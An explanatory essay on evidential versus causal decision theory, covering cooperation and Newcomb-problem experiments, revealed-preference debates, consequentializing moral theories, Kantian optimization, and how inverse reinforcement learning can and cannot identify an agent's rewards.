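People may also treat their own choices as evidence of what others will do. In a study by Tesar, 65 percent of players cooperated when they chose before predicting their partner's choice, compared with 42 percent when they predicted first. Those who chose first were also more likely to predict that their partner would cooperate (52 percent, compared with 39 percent). They may have based this prediction on their own choice, though they may also have been justifying that choice.

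### Moving first without being seen

An experimenter can separate evidential reasoning from a belief in influence by changing the order of hidden moves. Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared players who chose before their partner with players who chose after, when neither learned the other's choice. Players cooperated more when they went first.

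The order shouldn't matter to an EDT player, because her choice is as good a sign of what a similar person has done as of what that person will do. A fixed bonus doesn't depend on the order either. But someone who feels that her choice can influence another person's choice will feel this more easily if the other person hasn't chosen yet. The difference therefore counts against both a fixed bonus and evidential reasoning, although either could still explain why some players would cooperate in both positions.

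People behave similarly when there is no partner. Daley and Sadowski cite work by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people bet more on a coin about to be flipped than on one that had already landed out of sight, though a bet is no evidence about either coin.

To explain the order effect by utility, an observer would have to say that players enjoy taking the lead. People do value setting an example, but in this game nobody could see the example being set. The bonus would have to depend on a feature of the game that changes neither the payoffs nor what anyone knows.

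It doesn't follow that the players would say they had any influence. Shafir and Tversky call it *quasi-magical thinking* when people act as if they believed they had influence without believing it. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, identifies such thinking with evidential decision theory. The order effect is a reason to distinguish the two, since an evidential reasoner has no reason to care about moving first. A player might also sincerely deny any influence and still choose as a CDT agent who believed in it would, which weakens the assumption that an observer can learn the relevant credences by asking.

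### Holding an arm in cold water

In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky studied an act that could indicate good health but not cause it. Participants held an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could, exercised, and then did it again. Before the second attempt, the experimenters told them that there are two types of heart and that people with one type live longer. Half heard that people with the better type tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate it for less time.

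Most of the 38 participants changed their times in the direction that indicated a good heart. A liking for endurance can't explain this, because the direction differed between the groups, and probably few participants thought cold water would change their type of heart. The result counts against both a fixed bonus and a belief in influence, and Daley and Sadowski cite it as suggesting evidential reasoning.

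The diagnostic utility that Bodner and Prelec describe can easily explain the result. Leaving the arm in the water causes a reassuring belief, and a CDT agent may be willing to put up with some pain for that. But the belief is reasonable only if the participant doesn't know why she is leaving her arm in. If she does it just to get a good result, her time is little evidence about her heart. Only nine participants admitted that they had tried to change their times, so many of the others may have been deceiving themselves. EDT faces the same problem, because an act stops being evidence once the agent knows that she is doing it for the evidence.

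### Passive partners and different payoffs

An experimenter can also take away the partner's choice. In a 2012 experiment by the economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one of the two players chose her own act. If the friendlier name had made cooperating more enjoyable in itself, it should have done so with a passive partner too. The name seems more likely to have changed what players expected of each other. A utility can still explain the result if players enjoy cooperating only with someone who can cooperate in return, which is a modest assumption because many people feel that way.

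Cox, Karam and Murphy, in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, found that cooperation was slightly lower in every game when the human counterpart was removed, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against concern for the partner as the main reason for cooperating, and it is consistent with a warm glow that comes from the act alone. The implications for EDT depend on what replaces the partner, because a player's choice can be evidence about a move copied from people like her but not about a random one.

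Raising only the payoff from mutual cooperation doesn't show whether people follow EDT or get a fixed bonus of utility from cooperating. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), the four games differed only in that payoff. As it rose, cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent, and players also expected more of the others to cooperate. EDT predicts an increase in cooperation because mutual cooperation is worth more. But the payoff for defecting on a cooperator stayed the same, so each extra point for mutual cooperation reduced the gain from defecting on a cooperator by one point. Cooperation would therefore also rise among people whose fixed bonuses varied in size. To rule out this explanation, the experimenters would have had to raise both payoffs by the same amount, which would have kept that gain constant.

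### Players who return cooperation

Other experiments conflict with the pattern Shafir and Tversky found. In Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton's 2001 experiments with sequential prisoner's dilemmas, second movers were much more likely to cooperate if the first mover had cooperated, though this effect was weaker when cooperating cost them more. *Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* argues that many people treat the prisoner's dilemma as an *assurance game*, in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates.

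Such a player can follow CDT and have stable values. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator would cause her guilt equivalent to losing 20 points in the game with payoffs of 75, 30, 85 and 25. If she knows that her partner cooperated, she prefers 75 to 85 − 20 = 65 and cooperates. If she knows that her partner defected, she defects. If she doesn't know, she cooperates when she puts the chance that her partner will cooperate above one third. Her cooperation with a known cooperator can't come from evidential reasoning about her own payoff or from an attempt to influence her partner. A fixed bonus for cooperating can't explain it either, because a bonus big enough to outweigh the 10 points she gives up would also outweigh the 5 points she would lose by cooperating with a known defector, yet she defects in that case.

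Guilt of this kind doesn't explain the original experiment, in which only 16 percent cooperated with an opponent they knew had cooperated. The results may differ because a first mover in a sequential game takes a risk that the second mover can reward, whereas the players in the bonus group learned by luck about a move that their opponent had made without intending them to see it. In any case, an observer who doesn't check for reciprocity may mistake it for evidential reasoning, because both can make a player cooperate when she doesn't know her partner's move.

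### Newcomb experiments without a partner

Newcomb's problem avoids this confusion because there is nobody to repay. In Shafir and Tversky's version, 65 percent of participants took one box. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 230 points and taking both is worth 62.5. But a participant who follows CDT would also take one box if the act itself were worth just over 20 points to them. No group faced the same boxes without a predictor, so the experiment can't show how many people simply liked taking one box.

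*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies suggesting that beliefs about causes play a large role in people's choices. Participants imagined being offered $1,000 on a game show. A machine had already put $1,000,000 in their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which corresponds to taking one box. In the second, only 31 of 92 did.

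The second study added a sentence saying that the machine based its prediction on information collected before the show. The second study also asked participants what they would receive if the prediction was wrong, whereas the first asked only about correct predictions. Neither change makes refusing less enjoyable or a worse sign of the prediction. The paper concludes that most people who take one box tacitly assume that their choice affects the money, and that thinking about wrong predictions undermines this assumption. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies also recruited from different websites, and each excluded about 71 percent of its recruits, mostly for failing checks on attention and understanding.

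The paper cites an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that a CDT agent should take one box if it has a small credence that its choice affects the money. With these stakes, a credence above 0.1% (1,000/1,000,000) is enough if the effect would be certain to match the money to the choice. An observer who assumed that participants believed exactly what the story said about causation could then mistake such CDT agents for EDT agents.

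The participants who took the $1,000 did not clearly follow CDT either. The researchers asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. A causal theorist who cared only about money would hope to have refused, since refusing would mean the million was almost certainly in the bank. In the second study, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may have wanted to be consistent, or they may have ignored the machine's record, in which case taking the money would have been rational under EDT too.

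Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used real money and included the missing comparison group. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. Participants heard that either an AI system or a random device had determined what was in the second box. If the system predicted one box, or the device happened to select that option, the box held $3. The AI made no real predictions. These are the shares of people who took one box:

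| | Random device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 200 people | 26% | 41% |
| Second study, no interaction | 15.3% | 45% |
| Second study, after a chat with the AI or practice draws | 15.3% | 42% |

With the random device, taking one box indicated nothing about the $3. The people who took one box anyway may have liked the act, misunderstood the game or been gambling. A fixed extra utility for taking one box would have had the same effect in both conditions, so it can't explain the increase of 15 to 30 percentage points. A slight suspicion that the choice determined the contents doesn't explain it either, since with these stakes a participant following CDT would need a credence of more than one third in that possibility to take one box.

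EDT alone doesn't explain all the results. With $1 and $3 in the boxes, it recommends taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above two thirds. In the second study, participants on average thought the AI would match their choice about 62 percent of the time, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar answers. At 62 percent, taking one box is worth $1.86 under EDT and taking both is worth $2.14. An EDT participant with a utility bonus worth 30 cents for one-boxing would take one box with the AI and both with the random device, so a small fixed bonus combined with evidential reasoning fits the results better than either alone.

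The question about accuracy also asked only how often the AI would predict the choice that the person had made, but an observer needs to know how often it would have been right about the other choice too. Someone who thought that the AI predicted one box for nearly everyone could take one box and report a high accuracy without treating the choice as evidence of anything. One participant who took one box reported expecting the AI to predict that. Others tried to do the opposite of what they thought it would predict. In this game, a person who does so by taking one box wins nothing if the AI did predict two.

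Naito and Shirado compared statistical models of the second study and found that a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fitted best, slightly ahead of evidential reasoning alone. None of the models included a value for the act itself. A CDT model that added a bonus for the act only when there was a predictor could also have reproduced the difference between the conditions. Participants might have enjoyed going along with the AI, for example, but the bonus would have to be worth more than $1 with the AI and less than $1 with the random device. Participants rarely said that they preferred one option for its own sake.

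The effect also occurs with human predictors. In a third study, 303 people read stories such as one in which a company had already decided whether to offer an applicant a job, based on a prediction of whether the applicant would interview elsewhere. Across the stories, people gave up the additional benefit in 10.6 percent of cases without a predictor, 26.7 percent with an AI and 36.6 percent with a human expert. In the job story, however, declining the other interview may also have felt loyal, and loyalty matters more when the company is known to care about it.

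In a final study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results. When the AI always predicted two boxes, the rate of one-boxing fell but was still 30.6 percent in the last round, twice the rate with the random device in the second study. Some players may have been trying to teach the AI to expect one box, which would be a causal reason to keep taking one box. A better test of whether one-boxers were using EDT would give people a single choice, tell them how accurate the predictor was for each act, and randomly vary both that accuracy and the $3 prize.

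## Whether the two descriptions of an agent state different facts

Naito and Shirado's participants may have reasoned partly as EDT requires, or they may have followed CDT and enjoyed going along with a predictor. Looking for further evidence makes sense only if these explanations describe different facts about the participants. Some economists would deny that the facts differ, because they think utility only summarizes what people choose.

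### Edith and two agents who match her

Suppose that in every Newcomb problem Edith has faced, the predictor's accuracy was 0.99 and the prize was a million dollars, though the amount in the clear box varied. Faye has faced the same problems but follows CDT. She likes taking one box as much as gaining $490,000, and dislikes taking both as much as losing that amount. These act bonuses make her scores match Edith's, so the two have made the same choices so far, even when someone offered them a sure sum to give up their turn.

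An experimenter now tells them both that, in the next problem, the predictor has tossed a coin. The clear box holds $1,000. These are their scores:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Edith, before the news | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Faye, before the news | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Edith, after the news | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Faye, after the news | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Edith switches to both boxes and Faye does not. Edith would also now give up her turn for $600,000, which Faye would still refuse.

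Vera follows CDT too, but her bonus for taking one box is (q − 0.5)M, and she has an equal penalty for taking both. At an accuracy of 0.99, her bonus and penalty are the same as Faye's. When the predictor tosses a coin, both are zero, and she switches to taking both boxes, as Edith does. As long as her credence in a full box stays at 0.5, she agrees with Edith in every Newcomb problem.

### Utility as a summary of choices

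In *revealed preference theory*, a statement about someone's preferences just describes what they choose. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, criticize an uncompromising version that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended in 2008. Applied to Edith, the argument would run as follows:

1. Economists should test theories about people only against evidence of their choices.
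2. The content of such a theory consists only of what it implies about choices.
3. "Edith follows EDT and cares only about money" and "Edith follows CDT and has Vera's bonuses" imply the same choices.
4. The two descriptions therefore have the same content and differ only in notation.

The economist Ken Binmore similarly treats payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as a record of what players would choose, not as rewards they pursue. To find a player's payoffs, a theorist asks what she would do if she knew that her partner would cooperate, and if she knew that her partner would defect. If she would defect in both cases, defecting gets the higher number in both columns, and she must also defect when she doesn't know what her partner will do. Someone who cooperates is therefore not playing a prisoner's dilemma, and the theorist has written down the wrong payoffs.

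The step from known moves to unknown ones relies on the sure-thing principle, which some of Shafir and Tversky's players violated. Edith would violate it too. If she could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whether it was full or empty, whereas Faye would still take only one. Binmore's method therefore gives Edith payoffs equal to the money and classifies her as inconsistent, not as a CDT agent with a bonus. To avoid this, a theorist would have to let her payoffs depend on what she knows.

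Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define the payoffs of a game, and that it is misleading to suppose an experiment could discover them. One reason is that payoffs also rank outcomes that no player can choose between. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can't choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because each outcome also depends on the other player's choice.

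Thoma (2021) gives a more moderate defense of revealed preference in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and economists have fitted the same models to the choices of rats and pigeons. Thoma sees an advantage in a model that fits all these choices and leaves their mental causes open. She also doubts that the preferences in such models are states of mind. She might drink coffee one morning but tea the next, to stay calm for an important meeting. To make these choices consistent, a model has to include the meeting in its options, along with how good the tea is and how much of it is left. Her wish to stay calm explains why she drank tea, and she sees no reason to suppose that she also has an attitude toward the whole detailed option.

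As Thoma defines them, preferences cover what a person would choose as well as what she has chosen, so Edith and Faye have different preferences even before the experimenter tells them about the coin. But applying her definition requires some information about their minds. If a model listed the option only as "take one box", Edith's switch would look inconsistent. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts a limited mentalism about options, under which a theorist must describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. Taking one box after an accurate forecast and taking one box after a coin toss are then different options.

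This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that Edith's past choices imply nothing about what she will do after the coin toss. To predict that, a theorist needs something to connect the two problems. Both EDT with money as utility and CDT with Vera's bonuses can connect them. Faye's fixed bonuses can too, but they give the wrong prediction for Edith. Under revealed preference theory, therefore, only Edith and Vera are equivalent, and only if they would also make the same choices outside Newcomb's problem.

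### Utilities and rules as mental states

Representation theorems, such as Savage's, assign beliefs and utilities to a person based on the person's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that this doesn't establish that the person has those beliefs and utilities. For example, one could represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, even though it is a machine.

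They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but somehow leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put a woman in danger and knows how to do it, yet he acts to keep her safe. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires, because it depends only on his preferences.

A theorist needs a further assumption to conclude that the formula describes an agent's mental states. If the assumption is an empirical claim that people have the states in the formula, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it, because people regularly violate expected utility theory. For example, many would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If a theorist instead defines utility as whatever makes the formula fit, utility becomes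 "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out" and is no longer the kind of desire that people wanted to know about.

The same reasoning applies to an observer who attributes Vera's bonuses to Edith. If Edith has no feelings about taking one box, the description is false even though it predicts her choices. The news about the coin changes only beliefs in Edith's case, but in Vera's case it also changes how much she likes each act.

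A possible compromise is to treat as real only what all the fitting descriptions share. Lyle Zynda proposed this for beliefs. An observer can replace every credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.99 into 98. The new numbers keep propositions in the same order, and with a different decision rule they can yield the same choices. Zynda concluded that only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that nobody could then say that a person is much more confident of one thing than another, although such differences help explain why some bets take more thought. Treating only Edith's and Vera's rankings of acts as real would similarly leave out whether either of them enjoys taking one box.

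Dietrich and List compare beliefs and preferences to electrons, which physicists also can't observe directly. They see no reason for economists to rule out people's own reports or physiological measurements. An observer could therefore ask Vera whether she enjoys taking one box, or look for signs of pleasure. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could still be about something other than choices, just as archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived.

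Thoma classifies Dietrich and List as functionalists, who attribute a mental state to an agent because it helps explain what the agent does. EDT and Vera's bonuses explain the same choices, so to decide between them a functionalist would have to look at what else the supposed state affects, such as emotions or speech. Both descriptions may also be false as accounts of a person's mind, since someone who takes one box out of habit may have neither calculated any conditional probabilities nor felt any pleasure in the act.

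### Two traits in a simulation

Researchers can inspect the internal states of simulated agents. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) had 500 simulated agents each play prisoner's dilemmas with three neighbors. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one cooperated, it got U (below 0) and the defector got V (above 1). These payoffs determined which agents reproduced, but the agents could not see them. Each agent inherited its own perceived values of U and V.

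Agents also learned from experience. Let c be an agent's estimate of the probability that a neighbor will cooperate if the agent cooperates, and d its estimate if the agent defects. The agent aimed to cooperate when

c + (1 − c) · U > d · V

This is the EDT formula, with perceived payoffs as utilities. An agent could cooperate because it misperceived the payoffs or because it thought its act was connected to its neighbor's.

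The second possibility came from a form of quasi-magical thinking. Some agents imagined what they would have done in the neighbor's place and counted it as another observation. Suppose that an agent has cooperated four times and defected four times, and that its neighbors cooperated in half of each set of games. An ordinary learner estimates both probabilities at 0.5, while a quasi-magical learner estimates c at 0.7 and d at 0.3. Different agents can then reach the same choice in different ways:

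| | Perceived U, V | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, true payoffs | −0.3, 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Quasi-magical learner, true payoffs | −0.3, 1.3 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary learner, distorted payoffs | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Perceived payoffs and quasi-magical thinking evolved differently. When cooperating gave the neighbor about 4.3 times what the cooperator gave up, most agents came to perceive a game in which only cooperation was rational, and none perceived the true game. When the benefit was only about 2.1 times that loss, most perceived the payoffs roughly correctly. When the researchers let only perceived payoffs evolve, cooperation survived in harsher conditions than theory predicted. When they let only quasi-magical thinking evolve, agents cooperated less in the more favorable conditions.

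If an agent came to believe that its neighbors chose at random, its values of c and d would be equal. The quasi-magical learner in the table would then defect, while the agent with distorted payoffs would continue to cooperate. The researchers did not run this test, but the formula implies this result. For these agents, a description of their payoffs and a description of their inferences therefore state different facts. But the researchers built the two traits separately, so the simulation is no evidence that people's values and ways of reasoning are separate.

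### Rewriting moral theories

Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate about *consequentialism*, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many people think it is wrong to break a promise even if breaking it would make people slightly happier. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that a consequentialist can accommodate any plausible nonconsequentialist theory. The consequentialist takes whatever the theory counts against an act, such as the fact that it breaks a promise, and counts it against the act's outcome. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* the theory.

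The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that James Dreier went further, arguing that if two theories necessarily agree about which acts are right, they are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Portmore instead thinks the rewritten theory is better, because it keeps the appealing idea that people may do whatever has the outcome they ought to prefer. He therefore doesn't accept a ranking just because it gives the right verdicts. He compares the ranking with independent judgments about what people ought to prefer, and he is willing to revise the ranking or the verdicts. An observer could similarly demand independent evidence that a one-boxer likes the act before adding a bonus for it.

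Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories cannot take this form once consequentialism has a fixed meaning. He calls a theory consequentialist if exactly one ranking of outcomes, the same for every person and every set of options, fits all its verdicts. He proves this equivalent to three conditions. People facing the same options must have the same permissible choices. At least one option must always be permissible. And if one option is permissible and another is wrong, the second must be wrong whenever the first is available.

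A theory might permit any act that produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best alternative. If someone's options would produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so producing 100 is permissible and producing 80 is wrong. If the options would instead produce 100, 80 and 60, the threshold falls to 80, so producing 100 and producing 80 are both permissible. The first case requires ranking 100 above 80, while the second requires ranking them equally, so no single ranking fits both cases.

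A consequentialist could let the ranking of outcomes change with the options. Brown replies that too many rankings would then fit the theory. Nobody chooses between an outcome on one list of options and an outcome on another, so a theorist could rank such a pair either way without changing any verdict. There would no longer be a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize. An observer of Edith has a similar freedom if her bonus can vary with the problem.

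Brown's definition concerns only verdicts, so it leaves open whether a successful rewriting preserves a theory's reasons. W. D. Ross thought that a broken promise is bad because breaking it is wrong, whereas a consequentialist has to explain the wrongness by the badness. In an example from Christopher Howard, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Killing the sixth seems wrong because of that person's value. Howard objects that, on the rewritten theory, it is wrong because you ought to prefer keeping your own hands clean. Portmore answers that you ought to have this preference because you owe the victim respect, so the victim's value still explains why the killing is wrong.

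The same reply is less helpful to someone who rewrites EDT as CDT with Vera's bonuses, because causal theorists reject Edith's reason for taking one box and so can't use it to justify the bonus.

Theories with the same verdicts can also have different implications given new information. The encyclopedia describes a utilitarian who thinks that acts are right because God wills them and that God, being perfectly good, wills the greatest happiness. She agrees with ordinary utilitarians about every act. But if she became convinced that God wanted people to torture children for fun, she, unlike an ordinary utilitarian, would have to conclude that torture was right.

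### What each description predicts

This suggests a position between revealed preference theory and mentalism. People use a description of an agent to predict choices it hasn't made and to explain the ones it has. If one description is better for this than another, the difference matters even if nothing inside the agent corresponds neatly to a rule or a bonus. Guala holds the related view that preferences are dispositions, not patterns of behavior or mental states, and that these dispositions depend on beliefs and can have many different causes.

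On this view, the coin toss is enough to distinguish Edith from Faye, because describing Edith as having Faye's bonuses fits her record but does not predict her switch.

To distinguish Edith from Vera, we need a change that affects feelings but not beliefs. Suppose Vera's bonuses are real pleasures and displeasures, and a drug blocks them for an hour. Vera would then score the acts by money alone and take both boxes, while Edith would still take one. The two descriptions therefore predict different choices under the drug, although they agree about every Newcomb problem without the drug.

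A mentalist might reply that the drug could affect the two agents differently only if something inside them differed. That is probably true, but the difference need not be a rule or a bonus that anyone could find in either of them.

If no drug, argument or experience could make Edith and Vera choose differently, EDT would still explain Edith's choices more simply, since it needs no problem-dependent bonuses. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) argues that revealed preference theorists can explain choices by unifying them, without citing their causes. By this standard, even a theorist who ignores mental states has a reason to prefer EDT. But simplicity alone would not show that Edith had anything in her mind that Vera lacked, and it is hard to see what further difference a mentalist could point to.

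### Changing how people optimize

The economist John Roemer makes a similar appeal to explanation when he argues that cooperation comes from an unusual way of optimizing rather than from unusual preferences. Economists normally assume that each person asks whether she would do better by changing her own act while everyone else's stayed the same. To explain cooperation, they add terms such as altruism or a warm glow to her utility. Roemer objects that this makes her preferences exotic. In his alternative, *Kantian optimization*, she has ordinary preferences but asks whether she would prefer everyone to change in the same way.

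Suppose two people fish in a lake, and each catches 12 − X fish an hour, where X is the total number of hours they fish. If each maximizes her own catch, taking the other's hours as given, each fishes for four hours and catches 16 fish. A Kantian optimizer notices that both would do better if both cut their hours by a quarter. Each would then fish for three hours and catch 18. Either could catch 20.25 by fishing for 4.5 hours while the other still fished for three, but a Kantian optimizer doesn't consider changing her hours alone.

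A strong objection is that preferences can produce the same result. Each fisher could have a utility of x(12 − 2x) for fishing x hours, which is what she would catch if the other fished equally long. This is the utility of *homo moralis* with a κ of 1. A fisher who maximizes it in the ordinary way fishes for three hours, so her choice doesn't reveal whether her preferences or her way of optimizing is unusual.

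Roemer's account is simpler when the fishers differ. If one fishes for four hours and the other for two, neither would want both to increase or reduce their hours by the same percentage. To reproduce this with preferences, a theorist could give the first a utility of x(12 − 1.5x) and the second a utility of x(12 − 3x), although both care only about fish. Roemer can instead say that they want the same thing and optimize in the same way. But he still has to explain why someone would optimize like this when she knows that changing her hours won't change her neighbor's. A Kantian preference at least gives her a motive.

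Roemer's answer relies on trust, since he expects people to optimize this way when they think others will too. If a fisher learned that her neighbor chose his hours by rolling a die, she would lose that trust and go back to maximizing her own catch. *Homo moralis* with a κ of 1 would still fish for three hours.

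## Rewards attached to actions in reinforcement learning

Roemer changes how people optimize and keeps their preferences fixed. Machine learning researchers interpreting an agent's behavior usually do the reverse, assuming a way of optimizing and inferring the agent's preferences. The preferences they infer depend heavily on whether they allow the agent to value its actions or only the situations those actions lead to.

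In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical signal called *reward*. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, meaning its current situation, and takes an action that may move it to another state. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's action can't change the state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

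Researchers write the reward as R(s) if it depends only on the current state, R(s, a) if it also depends on the action, and R(s, a, s′) if it depends on the next state too. An act bonus like Carl's can be written as R(s, a), but not as R(s) unless the state records what the agent has done.

Consider a solar-powered robot with two rooms, a shaded one on the left and a sunny one on the right. Going left takes it to the shaded room or keeps it there, and going right does the same for the sunny room. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that it begins in the sun and 0 for each step that it begins in the shade, and γ is 0.9. These are its returns if it takes one action now and goes right ever after:

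| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| In the shaded room | 8.1 | 9 |
| In the sunny room | 9.1 | 10 |

Going right is better by 0.9 in both rooms.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward from its behavior. Engineers may only want a reward that helps a machine imitate an expert, but others want to know what a person prefers. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that any such method needs a behavioral model, which specifies how the agent's policy depends on its reward. The usual model assumes that the agent maximizes its return, perhaps with some random mistakes.

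Even under this assumption, many different rewards fit the same behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. For a reward of the form R(s), a policy is optimal if and only if its action in each state leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every state is then worth the same. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch mention another solution, which gives any positive reward for the action the agent takes and zero for the others. The utility that rewards whatever the agent did works the same way.

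Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Later researchers used the agent's mistakes. In a common model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's score, so worse actions are less likely but still possible. The robot's scores differ by 0.9 in this model too, so it goes right e^0.9 = 2.46 times as often as left, or 71 percent of the time. With zero reward, it would go each way half the time, so zero reward no longer fits its behavior.

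Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that economists and machine learning researchers use models that predict the same choice probabilities when suitably scaled. Economists attribute the variation in people's choices to random changes in payoffs that only the chooser sees, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a built-in preference for varied behavior.

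The mistakes still don't determine the reward. An agent with n states and k actions has nk rewards of the form R(s, a), but its policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined. For the robot, an observer has to infer four rewards from two independent probabilities.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a change to the reward that never affects which policies are optimal. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward with

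R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a long sequence of steps, each gain cancels the next loss, and only the first loss, −Φ(s₀), remains. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Let Φ be 9 for the robot's shaded room and 10 for its sunny room. Going right from the shade now gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and going left gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. The results for the sunny room are also 0 and −0.9. The new reward therefore doesn't depend on whether the room is sunny and only penalizes going left, yet the robot still goes right 71 percent of the time. Kang explains that, for agents of this kind with a known environment and discount factor, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they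 differ by potential shaping.

The difference matters once the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the robot so that going left leads to the sun. A robot rewarded for being in the sun will learn to go left, but one penalized for going left will keep going right and spend most of its time in the shade. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), researchers could ignore this ambiguity in many well-known methods because it did no harm in the tasks those methods were designed for, but it became a problem when they moved a recovered reward to a new environment.

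Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's study of bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model specifies. Magnac and Thesmar proved that choices then determine all the other rewards, if the discount factor is known. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But fixing the reward at the wrong value can lead to wrong predictions. An observer who set the reward for going right to zero in both rooms would infer the penalty for going left, and would predict the wrong behavior after the rewiring.

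Another solution is to watch the same agent in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this recovers R(s, a) up to a constant if the environments, or the agent's discount factors, differ in the right way. In the robot example, the rewiring makes the environments different enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives related conditions for two experts who share a reward. Varying the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem is a similar method, but the observer has to infer the decision rule as well as the utility.

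### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward has the form R(s), one environment may be enough. The robot's odds of going right then satisfy

ln(odds) = γ · [R(sun) − R(shade)]

With odds of 2.46 and γ = 0.9, the sunny room must be worth 1 more than the shaded one. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the odds, so an observer can learn only the difference between the rewards.

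*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses this restriction in a practical method. The algorithm trains a classifier to tell an expert's behavior from a learner's, while the learner tries to make the two indistinguishable. The classifier contains one term for the reward and another for the potential. The reward term can absorb the potential if it is allowed to depend on the action. The paper proves that a reward term that depends only on the state recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets certain conditions.

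One condition is that all states are *linked*. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and they are also linked if a chain of direct links connects them. The robot's rooms meet this condition because it can reach both from either one. But suppose a robot moves among two rooms upstairs and two downstairs, and must change floors at every step. The upstairs rooms are linked only to each other, and so are the downstairs rooms. With γ = 0.9, an observer could add 9 to the reward for each upstairs room and subtract 10 from the reward for each downstairs room without changing the robot's behavior.

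Linked states are not sufficient when actions have random results. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent with only one action, which may lead to any state. All the states are linked, but we can't infer anything about the agent's reward from its behavior. They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient if each action has only one possible result, or if each state offers as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

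Kang adds that, in practice, Fu and colleagues' algorithm requires the agent to visit enough of the environment and training to reach the exact solution. If actions have random results, the algorithm may be unable to represent that solution. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many environments are random or have states that are not linked. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the linking condition with a stricter one on the matrix of transition probabilities, but acknowledges that nobody can test this condition when the dynamics are unknown.

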